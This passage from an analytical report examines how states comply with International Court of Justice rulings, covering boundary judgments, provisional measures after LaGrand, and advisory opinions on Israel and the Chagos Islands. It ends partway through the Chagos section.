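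However, they verified only the withdrawal. Llamzon describes later reports that Libya was backing Chadian rebels in the Strip, as well as a Libyan diary for 1997 with a map that showed the Strip inside Libya. A longer mission might have established whether the reports were true. Still, Libya stopped making official claims to the territory, and the large-scale war of the 1980s did not resume.

The Aouzou Strip was also easier to hand over than Bakassi. It had few inhabitants and its uranium was unproven, and Qaddafi did not have to answer to a senate or face an election. These conditions probably did more to speed Libya's withdrawal than the UN observers did.

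### Two sea boundaries that the losers rejected

Colombia used the same constitutional argument as Nigeria but did not give in. In November 2012 the Court confirmed that Colombia owned a group of small Caribbean islands, but awarded Nicaragua large areas of sea around them. Eight days later Colombia announced its withdrawal from the Pact of Bogotá, the treaty that had allowed Nicaragua to sue. President Juan Manuel Santos said that the judgment could not apply without a treaty between the two countries, because Colombia's constitution allows national boundaries to be changed only by treaty. The Colombian Constitutional Court agreed in 2014.

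Colombia also declared a zone around its islands that extended into waters the judges had given to Nicaragua, and its navy kept patrolling there. Nicaragua went back to the Court and won again in 2022.

A treaty could have let Colombia accept the judgment, as the Greentree Agreement had for Nigeria. But no mixed commission brought the two sides together, and no group of powerful states pressed Colombia to sign. Colombia was a close ally of the United States, where Nicaragua's government had little support. Colombian public opinion was strongly against the judgment, and islanders who fished in the waters Colombia had lost had a direct interest in resisting it.

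Kenya likewise moved to leave the Court's jurisdiction before the judgment in its case with Somalia, withdrawing its standing declaration of acceptance a few weeks earlier, in September 2021. The Court gave Somalia most of a disputed triangle of more than 100,000 square kilometres, including waters where Kenya had licensed oil exploration. Kenya rejected the judgment, and the two governments have not set up anything like the Mixed Commission. Somalia has little leverage because it has almost no navy and has relied on Kenyan troops, among others, in its war against the jihadist group al-Shabaab.

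A maritime judgment should be easier to carry out than one on land because nobody has to put up boundary pillars, but it may also be easier to ignore. To defy a judgment on land, a state has to keep soldiers and officials visibly stationed on another state's territory. At sea, it can send an occasional patrol boat or leave a licence in force.

### Preah Vihear and the hill next to it

Thailand obeyed the ICJ's 1962 judgment on the Temple of Preah Vihear within weeks, but Thai and Cambodian troops were fighting nearby in 2025. The Court held that the temple stood on Cambodian territory and told Thailand to remove its guards from the site and its "vicinity". Thai soldiers left, but the Thai cabinet decided for itself how far the vicinity reached and marked the limit with a barbed-wire fence.

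The judges had relied on a French map of the frontier, but their order covered only the temple and its vicinity, so the two states continued to disagree about the rest of the frontier. Clashes broke out in 2008 and continued until 2011. Cambodia asked the Court to interpret its judgment, and in 2013 the judges held that the vicinity was the whole promontory the temple stands on. They left out the next hill, which Cambodians call Phnom Trap and Thais call Phu Makhuea.

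In July 2025 the Thai and Cambodian armies fought for five days along the border, including on that hill. At least 48 people died and about 300,000 fled. Much of the fighting took place far from Preah Vihear, around places the Court had never ruled on. In June Cambodia had said it would take four of these areas to the ICJ, but Thailand does not accept the Court's jurisdiction and wanted to negotiate.

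Military observers from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) monitored the ceasefire that followed. The two prime ministers signed a fuller declaration in October, but Thailand suspended it in November after a landmine injured its soldiers. Heavier fighting broke out in December and killed around a hundred people. A second ceasefire, on 27 December 2025, left troops in place and returned the question of where the border runs to the two countries' joint boundary commission.

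The ASEAN observers had a harder job than the UN group in the Aouzou Strip, because Thailand and Cambodia had not agreed on who should leave which territory. Observers can check whether a state has kept its promise to withdraw, but they can do little if it hasn't promised to.

The fighting shows how little of the border the judgments of 1962 and 2013 settled. It doesn't show that Thailand disobeyed the 1962 judgment, which it largely carried out, or that Webb's grade of full compliance with the 2013 judgment was wrong at the time. Cameroon, by contrast, had asked for a ruling on the whole boundary, from Lake Chad to the sea, and got one.

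### Twenty-nine rulings and one failure

These troubled cases are a poor guide to how often boundary judgments fail. The most useful source on that is the table in Mitchell and Hensel (2007), *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues*, which covers rulings by the ICJ and its predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice. Mitchell and Hensel searched newspapers, diplomatic histories and reference works to find out what happened after each ruling, up to May 2007. They counted compliance only if both sides accepted and implemented the terms.

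| Did both sides comply? | Territory | Rivers | Sea | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 15 | 2 | 8 | 25 (86%) |
| Yes, after going back to court | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 (10%) |
| No | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 (3%) |

The one failure is the Danube dams case between Hungary and Slovakia. Mitchell and Hensel coded it as non-compliance because more than five years had passed without a settlement, although the Court had ordered only negotiations.

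Some of the successes are also doubtful. The table counts both 1974 judgments against Iceland as obeyed, although Iceland held out until the law changed. It also counts Nigeria as having complied, although Nigeria was still administering part of Bakassi in May 2007. Three of the 29 rulings, from 1923 to 1925, were advisory opinions of the Permanent Court rather than judgments. If the two Icelandic cases are counted as failures and the three advisory opinions are excluded, the rate falls from 28 of 29 (97%) to 23 of 26 (88%), which is still very high.

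Mitchell and Hensel also found that the good record did not come from democracies. Both sides complied in all nine cases between two non-democracies and in all five mixed cases, and the only failure was between two democracies. But one failure is too few to show whether the type of government makes any difference.

The table also leaves out six cases that the Court found it could not decide, such as the one between Greece and Turkey over the Aegean Sea. If Turkey had lost a case it never agreed to, it might well have refused to comply. Disputes that neither side could take to court are missing too. Because the table covers only cases that reached judgment, it does not show how states would behave if a court could rule on every border.

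The table also ends too early to include the open refusals by Colombia and Kenya. All ten of its maritime rulings count as obeyed, so anyone using it in 2007 would have expected both countries to comply.

### Does the court take the blame?

A common explanation for the good record is that both governments often want a settled boundary, but neither can risk being seen to give land away. A court ruling lets the losing government tell its voters that the judges made the decision.

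Some good evidence supports the first half of this story. In *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement* (2006), the political scientists Todd Allee and Paul Huth compared when states took territorial disputes to court and when they negotiated. Leaders were more likely to choose a court when they faced strong domestic opposition and when the public cared a lot about the territory, as one would expect if they wanted political cover. But the study is about the decision to go to court, not whether political cover also makes the losing state comply.

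If it does, states that took their dispute to court together, and so both showed that they wanted a ruling, should comply more readily than states that were sued. The cases above fit this prediction only loosely.

| Case | Who went to court | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| El Salvador/Honduras (1992) | Both | Both accepted at once; 14 years to mark the line |
| Libya/Chad (1994) | Both | Withdrawal in under four months |
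| Hungary/Slovakia (1997) | Both | No settlement |
| Cambodia v. Thailand (1962) | Cambodia | Withdrawal within weeks; later fighting over the surroundings |
| Cameroon v. Nigeria (2002) | Cameroon | Troops left after four years |
| Nicaragua v. Colombia (2012) | Nicaragua | Resistance |
| Somalia v. Kenya (2021) | Somalia | Rejection |

Both outright refusals came from states that another state had sued, but Thailand and Nigeria were also unwilling defendants, and both withdrew. These seven cases were picked partly because they are well known, so they can't show whether states that are sued comply less often. In a broader comparison, Llamzon found that how a case reached the Court predicts little about compliance.

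Libya went to court by agreement but fits the explanation badly, because Qaddafi doesn't seem to have been hoping for a respectable way to lose. According to Llamzon, he had helped Idriss Déby take power in Chad in 1990 and was surprised when Déby announced that he would keep pursuing the claim. Libya had done well in two earlier cases at the Court, so Qaddafi may have expected to win. He did want better relations with other African governments, which may better explain why he obeyed the ruling.

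Nigeria fits this explanation better. Obasanjo complained about the judgment in public but eventually carried it out, blaming the law for what he was giving up. He could have done this when the judgment was issued in October 2002, but it took him until 2006. The judgment may have made a withdrawal easier to defend without making him want to withdraw.

In Colombia, blaming the Court worked against compliance. Santos attacked the judgment much as Obasanjo had, then used its unpopularity as a reason not to carry it out. A government can look weak if it obeys a ruling that the public has come to see as an outrage. Blaming the Court therefore seems to help a government comply mainly when it already wants to settle, and that wish is hard to establish except by looking at whether the government settled. What leaders said in private before they knew the result would be better evidence.

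### Guyana and Venezuela are next

The ICJ will soon rule on a much bigger dispute, over Venezuela's claim to the Essequibo region, which makes up about two-thirds of Guyana's territory. An arbitral tribunal drew the present border in 1899, and the two sides marked and formally accepted it in 1905. Venezuela began to call the award void in 1962, according to Guyana's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *127th Anniversary of the Arbitral Award of 3 October 1899*. Guyana sued in 2018 to have the award confirmed. The hearings ended on 11 May 2026, and a judgment is expected early in the new year, according to Jamaica Observer's *Guyana reaffirms confidence in International Court of Justice* (2026).

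Venezuela argued its claim to Essequibo before the ICJ in May, but in November President Delcy Rodríguez's government declared its "total non-recognition" of the Court and of any decision on the territory (De La Cruz, *Venezuela reaffirms historic defense of Guayana Esequiba and disowns interference*, 2026). Venezuela insists that a 1966 agreement requires direct negotiations. Guyana has refused to negotiate and says it will abide by the judgment (Jamaica Observer, *Guyana rules out talks with Venezuela over Essequibo*, 2026).

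Venezuela's statement is weak evidence that it will defy the ruling, because Libya and Nigeria also rejected judgments at first and later carried them out. But they did so after they had lost, while Rodríguez has rejected the ruling in advance, which makes it harder to blame the judges if Venezuela later makes a concession.

Venezuela would also have to do unusually little to comply. Guyana already governs Essequibo, so if Guyana wins, Venezuela would mostly have to leave things as they are. The main exception is the eastern half of Ankoko, a river island that Venezuela has occupied since 1966. Venezuela could therefore reject the judgment for decades and still do nearly everything it requires.

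The maritime boundary may cause more trouble. ExxonMobil says it is ready to explore the part of its Stabroek oil block that the dispute has kept off limits, according to Kaieteur News' *Exxon ready to explore north-west Stabroek after ICJ ruling* (2026). But the Court's jurisdiction in this case covers only the land boundary, so even a complete victory would leave Guyana without an agreed maritime boundary where Exxon wants to explore.

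## Did provisional measures work better once the Court declared them binding?

States seem to have obeyed the ICJ's provisional measures more often since 2001, when the Court declared them binding. But they still obey them much less often than final judgments, and it is hard to show that the declaration caused the improvement. In the wars of the 2020s, governments have mostly ignored these orders.

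### What an applicant has to show

ICJ cases take years, and a state can destroy what the case is about long before the judgment. Either side can therefore ask for provisional measures, and the Court's rules give these requests priority over all other cases. Ukraine sued Russia on 26 February 2022, two days after the invasion, and the Court issued an order on 16 March.

Saengkrai and Yüksel (2026), in *The LaGrand effect*, list five conditions that recent orders apply:

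- The Court must appear, at first sight, to have jurisdiction over the case.
- The rights that the applicant wants to protect must be plausible.
- The measures must be linked to those rights.
- The rights must be at risk of harm that a final judgment could not repair.
- The matter must be urgent, which means that the risk is real and imminent.

The Court first spelled out the plausibility condition in 2009 and has applied it unevenly since. Sometimes it asks only whether the right could exist under the treaty. In most recent cases it also requires some evidence that the other state is violating the right. Either test is much easier to pass than the test for a final judgment. The Court can therefore order a state to stop doing something and decide years later that it had no power to judge that conduct.

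### Was anyone bound before 2001?

For its first fifty years the Court issued these orders without saying whether states had to obey them. Some lawyers argued that the orders were not binding, citing the soft English wording of Article 41 and state sovereignty. Others cited the equally authoritative French text, under which measures "must" be taken, and argued that a court cannot do its job if one party may destroy the other's rights while the judges deliberate.

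Saengkrai and Yüksel note that the dispute over whether provisional measures were binding mattered more to scholars than to governments. Iran in 1951, Iceland in 1972 and France in 1973 all ignored orders, but they also denied that the Court had jurisdiction over them. A government that denies jurisdiction has a reason to disobey even if such orders are generally binding.

### The execution of Walter LaGrand

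Arizona sentenced the brothers Karl and Walter LaGrand, both German nationals, to death for a killing during a bank robbery in 1982. The authorities had not told them that they could ask the German consulate for help, although a treaty on consular relations required it. Arizona executed Karl in February 1999. Germany sued the United States on 2 March, the day before Walter was due to be executed. The next day, without holding a hearing, the Court ordered the United States to take "all measures at its disposal" to keep him alive until the final judgment.

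The State Department passed the order to Arizona's governor without comment. The US Solicitor General told the Supreme Court that such orders were not binding, and the Supreme Court declined to stop the execution. Arizona executed Walter LaGrand that evening.

Germany continued the case, and in June 2001 the judges held that the United States had breached a legal duty. They relied mainly on the purpose of the Statute, which is to let the Court settle disputes by binding decisions, and of Article 41, which is to prevent either party from defeating a decision in advance by destroying the other's rights. In the Court's words, "the power to indicate provisional measures entails that such measures should be binding". The drafters of the original text had preferred "indicate" to "order" because the Court had no means of enforcing its orders, but the judges answered that a measure can be binding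 even if the Court cannot enforce it.

This argument better supports the need for binding orders than the claim that states had agreed to them. *The Binding Nature of Provisional Measures of the International Court of Justice* (2003) doubted that one judgment had settled the issue, but the Court has kept to its position since.

The consequences for the United States were mild. The judges declared that the United States had breached the order and went no further, since Germany had not asked for compensation. If Germany had, they added, they would have taken into account the shortage of time and the unsettled law. More importantly for later cases, the Court held that whenever it has jurisdiction over a dispute, it can also decide whether a party disobeyed an interim order in that dispute.

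### Counting obedience before and after

Schulte, who was positive about final judgments, found the record for provisional measures "far from satisfactory", as Garay and colleagues report. Most of the orders Schulte could judge came before LaGrand. The Court had indicated measures in 13 cases by the end of 2000. The table gives a rough grading of them.

| Case | What happened after the order | Obeyed? |
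| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain v. Iran (1951) | Iran rejected the order and kept control of the British oil company's operations | No |
| Britain and West Germany v. Iceland (1972, two cases) | Iceland kept enforcing its new fishing limit | No |
| Australia and New Zealand v. France (1973, two cases) | France continued its nuclear tests in the atmosphere | No |
| United States v. Iran (1979) | Iran kept the hostages for another year | No |
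| Nicaragua v. United States (1984) | The United States kept supporting the Contra rebels | No |
| Burkina Faso/Mali (1986) | Both sides withdrew their troops | Yes |
| Bosnia v. Yugoslavia (1993) | Yugoslavia did not use its influence to prevent the Srebrenica massacre | No |
| Cameroon v. Nigeria (1996) | Clashes continued, and each side blamed the other | Unclear |
| Paraguay v. United States (1998) | Virginia executed Ángel Breard | No |
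| Germany v. United States (1999) | Arizona executed Walter LaGrand | No |
| Congo v. Uganda (2000) | Ugandan forces continued to commit abuses in Congo | No |

States clearly obeyed in one of 13 cases. Giving credit for partial compliance would raise the rate, but it would still be low.

The usual estimate is that states have complied with about half of the Court's provisional measures since it declared them binding in LaGrand. The lawyer Matei Alexianu, quoted by Garay and colleagues, wrote in 2023 that compliance was "hovering around 50%" but falling as the Court took on more controversial cases. Beamguard's *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* and Khayyat's *In the Public Eye* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) give the same figure for the period since LaGrand. These sources are probably repeating one estimate, so their agreement is little extra evidence for it.

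The compliance rate therefore rose after LaGrand, if these counts are at all comparable, but there is no good evidence that LaGrand caused the rise. The cases changed too. In 2014, for example, the Court told Australia to keep sealed some documents it had seized from a lawyer for Timor-Leste, and Australia did, which was much easier than ending a war or giving up a nuclear test programme. Vosloo (2024), in *State Compliance with Provisional Measures Orders of the ICJ*, recorded compliance with orders from May 1947 to the end of 2023, focusing on LaGrand's impact. The dataset is open, so other researchers can regrade the orders and see how much the answer depends on the coding.

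The death penalty cases are similar enough to compare. Both orders issued before 2001 failed. Two of the three issued since then succeeded. The United States executed none of the men named in the 2003 Avena order while that case was pending, and Pakistan obeyed an order in 2017. The third failed when Texas executed José Medellín in 2008. This is an improvement, but there are too few cases to conclude much. It is hard to see any improvement in cases involving armed conflict.

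### More requests, narrower orders

Applicants and judges did change their behaviour around 2001. Saengkrai and Yüksel studied all 164 contentious cases from 1947 to 2024, of which 60 included a request for provisional measures. They split each request into its separate items, 252 in all, and coded whether the Court had granted each one fully, partly or not at all.

| | Before 2001 | After 2001 |
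| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases with a request | 33% | 42% |
| Items requested per case with a request | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| Cases with a request in which the Court ordered something | 39% | 67% |
| Measures ordered that nobody had requested | 23 | 10 |

Since 2001, states have asked for about twice as many measures per case as before, a statistically significant increase. The share of cases with a request also rose, but not by a statistically significant amount. The Court granted about as many measures in full after 2001 as before. Because states had asked for many more, the share granted in full fell from about 20% to about 12%.

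The Court has become more likely to order at least some measures, contrary to what Saengkrai and Yüksel expected. But it tends to grant less than the applicant requests, for example by narrowing the subject or putting obligations on both sides. This caution is clearest in cases that involve neither armed hostilities nor a threat to human life, where the probability that the Court refuses a requested item rose by about 30 percentage points and the probability that it grants one in full fell by about 15.

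Saengkrai and Yüksel warn that their design shows only correlation. Since 2001, states have hired more specialist lawyers and learned from earlier cases, and the judges and the kinds of dispute have changed. If applicants add weaker items to their requests, the Court will refuse more of those items even if its standards stay the same. But weaker requests would not explain why the judges now rarely order measures that nobody requested. That change fits better with the idea that the judges take more care with binding orders.

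Narrower orders should also be easier to obey. Some of the apparent rise in compliance since 2001 could come from judges asking for less.

### Myanmar, Russia, Israel and Azerbaijan

In January 2020 the Court ordered Myanmar to take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts against the Rohingya, to preserve evidence and to report regularly. Myanmar's government issued presidential directives to officials and submitted its reports. But Garay and colleagues count the order as largely ignored, because attacks on the Rohingya continued and some resembled those of 2017. The 2017 killings, over which The Gambia had sued, came before the order and so could not breach it. Not every later attack in Rakhine State is a breach by Myanmar either, because the Arakan Army, a rebel force that now controls most of the state, is also accused of killing Rohingya. But the conduct of Myanmar's own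 army is hard to reconcile with the order.

In March 2022 the Court ordered Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine immediately. Russia refused and continued the war. Webb reports that the Kremlin's spokesman said Russia could not take the decision into account because it had not consented.

In February 2024 the judges partly agreed with Russia about jurisdiction. They found that they could decide whether Ukraine had committed genocide in its eastern regions, as Russia alleged, but not whether Russia had broken the Genocide Convention by invading on a false pretext. The order to suspend the invasion had rested on the second claim. Tropper thinks the order probably lapsed with that judgment (*When Does the Obligation to Comply with Provisional Measures End?*, Völkerrechtsblog, 2024). Austria, the Czech Republic, Finland and Slovenia argued that such an order stays in force until the final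 judgment unless the Court revokes it. On either view Russia was in breach for almost two years, because losing jurisdiction does not cancel the duty retroactively.

The Court issued three orders against Israel in 2024. The Journal (2024) reported that before the first order, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said, "Nobody will stop us – not The Hague". In January the Court told Israel to take all measures within its power to prevent genocide in Gaza, to punish incitement and to let in humanitarian aid. In March it demanded more aid, and in May it ordered Israel to halt its offensive in Rafah.

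Israel responded to the case in some ways. Before the January order, its attorney general warned that calls to harm civilians could be criminal, and the government declassified documents meant to show that it had tried to protect them. But the Rafah offensive continued after the May order, and in March 2025 Israel blocked all aid to Gaza for about eleven weeks. Israel read the May order as forbidding only operations that could destroy the population, and some judges read it similarly. That reading is harder to apply to the orders on aid. The case is pending, and the Court has not ruled on whether Israel breached the orders.

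Armenia obtained several orders against Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-populated region inside Azerbaijan. In December 2021 the Court ordered Azerbaijan to protect Armenian prisoners and cultural sites and to prevent incitement of racial hatred. In February 2023 it ordered Azerbaijan to ensure free movement on the Lachin corridor, the only road from the region to Armenia. The blockade of the corridor continued, and in September Azerbaijan took the whole region by force. More than 100,000 Armenians fled. The Court then ordered Azerbaijan to let them return safely, but hardly any have gone back. Garay and colleagues cite an assessment that Azerbaijan failed to comply with several, if not all, of the orders. In the peace treaty they initialled in August 2025, the two governments agreed to drop their claims against each other, which would leave the question of breach undecided.

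Pakistan, by contrast, obeyed the order it received in May 2017. The ICJ told it to take all measures at its disposal to keep Kulbhushan Jadhav, an Indian national on death row, alive until the final judgment, and he was still alive after that judgment in 2019. The wording was almost the same as in LaGrand, but the Pakistani authorities controlled the execution and had more than a day to react, while the US government had to deal with a state governor and a deadline that evening. Pakistan also had very little to lose by obeying, and Jadhav was more useful alive in its dealings with India, so it might have waited even without the order.

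### What disobedience costs

When a state breaches provisional measures, the Court usually responds by declaring the breach. It did so in 2007 over Bosnia and in 2015 in a dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. Nicaragua's breach of a first order had forced Costa Rica to seek a second, and Costa Rica asked that Nicaragua pay for the extra proceedings. The Court refused, but four judges objected that a state should bear the cost when its disobedience makes another hearing necessary.

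A 2024 ruling in another dispute between Ukraine and Russia made these declarations somewhat more important. In 2017 the Court had ordered Russia to stop restricting the Mejlis, the representative body of the Crimean Tatars, and had told both sides not to aggravate the dispute. The judges later found that Ukraine had not proved that the ban on the Mejlis was racial discrimination. They still held that Russia had breached the order by keeping the ban, and by aggravating the dispute with its 2022 invasion. An applicant can therefore lose its main claim and still win a finding that the order was breached. Saengkrai and Yüksel think this gives states another reason to ask for provisional measures.

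When the Court finds that it has no jurisdiction, it has so far said nothing about whether a state breached its provisional measures. Georgia asked for a finding of breach against Russia and did not get one. Some scholars argue that the judges could still rule on breach, because their power to order provisional measures comes from the Statute and does not depend on consent to the particular case. Others worry that this would let an applicant get around the need for consent.

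The Court also does not usually look for breaches on its own initiative. In December 2023 it ordered Venezuela not to change the situation in the disputed Essequibo region, and two days later Venezuela held a referendum on annexing it. Magliveras (2025) observes that Guyana did not complain to the Court about the referendum and that the judges did not take it up. When the Court ordered Venezuela in May 2025 not to hold elections for the region, the government "categorically" rejected the order and held the elections later that month.

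### Perfect reporting, poor obedience

States are much better at reporting to the Court than at carrying out the rest of its orders. Khayyat puts compliance with reporting duties at 100%, against about 50% for the substance of the orders. Reporting is easy, and the government decides what to include. A report can list new directives and committees without showing that they have made anyone safer.

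The perfect reporting rate also depends on which states the Court asks to report. It did not require reports from Russia in 2022, although it had required them from Myanmar two years earlier. Gapsa (2022) suggests that the judges may have expected Russia not to comply. If the Court asks only states that are likely to answer, we can infer little about the others from the reporting rate.

Since 2020, a committee of three judges has been able to examine information about each order and recommend further steps. In December 2025 the Court amended Article 78 of its rules, with effect from 2 February 2026. The new text confirms that the Court may demand reports by a deadline. It says the Court "shall" publish them, in whole or in part, as soon as possible after hearing the parties' views, unless a party objects and the Court decides otherwise.

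The Court had previously kept nearly all such reports secret. According to Khayyat, the only exceptions were those in the Icelandic fisheries cases, which appeared in print in 1975. On 12 January 2026, before the new rule was in force, the Court published all twelve of Myanmar's reports, almost 1,600 pages, together with The Gambia's comments. Neither side had objected.

Publishing states' reports should make it easier for journalists, UN investigators and other governments to check them against the facts. But *The ICJ's New Rules on Provisional Measures Reports* (2026) warns that some states may stop reporting if they expect their reports to be made public, while others may use them as propaganda. The new rule also gives the opposing party no express right to publish a reply. That would be easy to fix, and in the Myanmar case the Court published the replies anyway.

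Objections by the parties may matter more. Khayyat notes that the Court has never published a party's written pleadings when that party expressly objected. If the judges treat reports the same way, the states with most to hide will be able to keep theirs secret. The law of the sea tribunal already publishes such reports, so the Court has a working example.

### Do orders matter if states ignore them?

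Writing just after the first Gaza order, Alexianu argued that critics who look only at obedience miss much of what an order does, and described three other effects. An order gives governments, UN bodies and national courts a reason to put pressure on the state. It gives both parties some indication of how strong their cases are. It also affirms shared values, such as the duty to prevent genocide.

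The first effect is the easiest to test. *The Dialogic Function of ICJ Provisional Measures Decisions* (Ramsden and Jiang, 2022) examined how UN political bodies reacted to the Court's orders in cases about peace, security and human rights. It found that the orders prompted debate and resolutions, but far from consistently.

In the Tehran hostage crisis, the Court's order gave arguments to both supporters and opponents of sanctions against Iran. The Security Council had already demanded the hostages' release when the Court issued its order in December 1979. Two weeks later, the Council deplored Iran's defiance of both the demand and the order and threatened sanctions. But when the United States proposed them, Mexico objected that they would conflict with the order, which had also told the United States and Iran not to increase tension. The Soviet Union then vetoed the sanctions.

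In April 1993, eight days after the Court's order to prevent genocide in Bosnia, the Bosnian government asked the UN Security Council to enforce it. The Council passed a resolution the same day that declared Srebrenica a safe area. The order probably helped to produce this quick international action, but the action did not protect the people it was meant for. Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 men and boys from Srebrenica in 1995.

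Alexianu conceded that pressure had failed to move Russia, but expected it to work better on Israel, which depends on Western allies and cares about its reputation. The evidence for this is thin. In February 2024 a Dutch appeal court ordered the government to stop exporting F-35 fighter jet parts to Israel, but it based its ruling on the risk of serious violations of humanitarian law, which it could find without the ICJ's order. On 28 March the ICJ ordered Israel to let more aid into Gaza. Israel announced a week later that it would open more routes, hours after President Joe Biden had warned Netanyahu that American policy would depend on such steps. Biden's warning explains the timing better than the ICJ's order does, though the order may have made the warning easier to justify.

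States ask for more provisional measures than they used to, even though they can see how often others disobey them, which suggests that applicants think orders are worth having. This supports Alexianu, although it shows only that an order is useful to the applicant's government. If the Court finds a plausible risk of genocide, the government can cite that finding in the media, in other courts and at the UN, whether or not this helps the people at risk.

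It is hard to test whether orders affirm shared values by looking at what states do. An order also gives little information about the final result, because the conditions for getting one are so easy to meet. Qatar, for example, won an order against the United Arab Emirates in 2018 and then lost on jurisdiction. The best example of an interim decision leading to a settlement is a dispute over a Danish bridge that would have blocked the passage of tall oil rigs from Finland. The Court refused Finland's request for provisional measures in 1991, so Denmark had no order to obey. According to scholars cited by Ramsden and Jiang, the decision still induced Denmark to negotiate, and the two countries settled.

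## Do states act on advisory opinions that do not bind them?

When the ICJ has advised that a particular state must change course, that state has usually refused, at least at first. Israel still occupies territory the Court thinks it must leave, and Britain still governs the Chagos Islands more than seven years after an opinion against it. But UN bodies, other tribunals and national courts all use these opinions, which can make refusing more damaging for the state. Governments take the proceedings seriously. Garay and colleagues count 117 states that made written submissions in at least one of three recent proceedings, on Chagos, climate change and Israel's occupation.

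### What is there to comply with?

An advisory opinion contains no orders, and Sthoeger notes in *How Do States React to Advisory Opinions?* that nobody can take one to the Security Council for enforcement. But if the judges advise that customary law forbids a state to hold a territory, that law binds the state with or without the opinion. ICJ judge André Gros argued in 1972 that the Court's legal reasoning carries the same weight in opinions as in judgments, since "there are no two ways of declaring the law".

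A government must obey a final judgment even if it thinks the judges got the law wrong. After an advisory opinion, it can keep its own view of the law and say it is complying with that, and it is in breach only if the Court was right. "Compliance" is therefore a contested word here. A government that dislikes an opinion will usually say there is nothing to comply with, while its critics treat the opinion much like a judgment. It is easier to ask whether the state did what the judges thought the law required.

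Some governments also object that advisory opinions get around the need for consent. The General Assembly can ask the Court about a dispute even if a state involved has not agreed to be sued over it. The judges can decline to answer for compelling reasons, but they have never done so when the Assembly asked.

### The wall in the West Bank

In 2002 Israel began building a barrier of fences and concrete walls, which it said was needed to stop suicide bombers. Much of the route ran inside the occupied West Bank. The Assembly asked the Court about the legal consequences, and in July 2004 the judges advised, by 14 votes to one, that building the wall in occupied territory was illegal. They said Israel had to stop building there, take down what it had built and compensate people for the damage. They added that other states must not recognise the situation or help to maintain it.

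Israel rejected the opinion. Eleven days after the Court issued it, the Assembly voted by 150 to six to demand that Israel meet the duties the Court had identified. The Assembly also asked for a register of the damage and set one up in a later resolution. The UN office in Vienna that keeps the register has collected more than 70,000 claims. They are preserved as evidence in case there is ever a settlement, but the office has no power to award compensation and no money to pay it.

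Israel's Supreme Court considered the opinion in 2005, in a case about a stretch of the wall near the settlement of Alfei Menashe. It held that the ICJ's interpretation of international law deserved "its full appropriate weight", but declined to treat the whole wall as illegal. It continued to examine each segment separately, and told the government to reconsider this one. Sthoeger describes the disagreement as mainly factual. The Israeli judges thought the ICJ had known too little about Israel's security needs. Israel was partly responsible for this, because its submission to the ICJ had dealt only with whether the ICJ should give an opinion.

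Israel did change the wall's route, but probably mainly because of a ruling by its own Supreme Court. The route planned in early 2004 would have cut off about 16% of the West Bank, and later versions cut off nearer 10%. Nine days before the ICJ gave its opinion, the Supreme Court had rejected about 30 kilometres of the route. That ruling bound the Israeli government, which redrew the route to comply.

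Israel kept building the barrier after the ICJ's advisory opinion. It had built about 190 kilometres when the case was before the court, and the UN's humanitarian office has since put the finished length at around 460 kilometres, roughly two-thirds of the plan. Most of the route is still inside the West Bank.

Outside Israel, the opinion has been most useful as a source of law. The Security Council recalled it in a 2016 resolution against Israeli settlements. The European Union's Court of Justice cited it in 2019, when it ruled that food from the settlements must carry a label saying so. Dutch prosecutors investigated a crane company that had worked on the wall, but dropped the case in 2013. None of these actions led Israel to move the wall, though the labelling ruling changed what importers had to do.

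### Two more opinions on Israel

In July 2024, twenty years after the Wall opinion, the judges looked at the occupation as a whole. Their main finding, quoted in a United Nations (2025) record of an Assembly debate, was that Israel's presence in the occupied territory is "unlawful and must be ended as rapidly as possible". They also advised that Israel must stop building settlements and remove the settlers.

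The opinion set no deadline for Israel to end its presence. In September 2024 the Assembly demanded, by 124 votes to 14 with 43 abstentions, that Israel do so within twelve months, but this demand was not binding either. Israel did not withdraw. In August 2025, a month before the deadline, it approved about 3,400 homes in a settlement project east of Jerusalem that earlier governments had put off for decades.

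The opinion had more effect on some states that were already critical of the occupation. Ireland's government had resisted a bill to ban trade with the settlements, partly on legal grounds. In October 2024 it said that the opinion had changed the legal position and that it would take the bill forward. The judges can give a government that wants to act a new legal argument by describing the duties of third states, though they cannot make other governments stop trading.

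The Assembly's next request, in December 2024, was narrower. Israel had passed laws that effectively banned UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees and the main provider of aid in Gaza, and the Assembly asked what duties Israel had towards the UN's work in the occupied territory. AURDIP's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Israel's Obligations* (2025) explains that the question did not cover the consequences of breaking those duties. The International Court of Justice (2025) dismissed an argument that the request was an abuse of process and gave its opinion on 22 October 2025.

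The judges advised that Israel must agree to and facilitate UN relief schemes, including UNRWA's, according to AP's *Top UN court says Israel must allow UN relief agency to supply* (2025). The opinion overlaps with the binding interim orders on aid in South Africa's case against Israel, and those orders had not secured steady access either. The General Assembly endorsed the opinion in December by 139 votes to 12, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Resolution Endorsing ICJ Opinion on Israel's Obligations, Including Cooperation with UNRWA* (2025). Israel kept its ban on UNRWA, and in January 2026 Israeli crews demolished buildings at the agency's compound in East Jerusalem.

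Even if more aid had reached Gaza that autumn, it would be hard to attribute the increase to the opinion, because a US-brokered ceasefire had begun twelve days before the judges issued it.

### The Chagos Islands

Chagos is the best evidence that an advisory opinion can change what a powerful state does. Britain separated the islands from its colony of Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent. It then removed the inhabitants, as many as 2,000 people, so that the United States could build a military base on Diego Garcia, the largest island. According to ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (2026), about 2,500 people, most of them American, are at the base today.

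Mauritius could not sue Britain at the ICJ, because Britain's declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction excludes disputes with Commonwealth members. It went instead to the UN General Assembly, which asked the Court for an advisory opinion in 2017. In February 2019 the judges advised, by 13 votes to one, that Britain had not lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius and must end its administration of the Chagos Islands as rapidly as possible.

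In May 2019 the Assembly voted 116 to six, with 56 abstentions, to give Britain six months to leave. Britain let the deadline pass, stressing that the opinion was not binding. It repeated an older promise to hand over the islands once it no longer needed them for defence. A 2015 arbitration award had found that promise legally binding, but Britain could decide when the condition was met.

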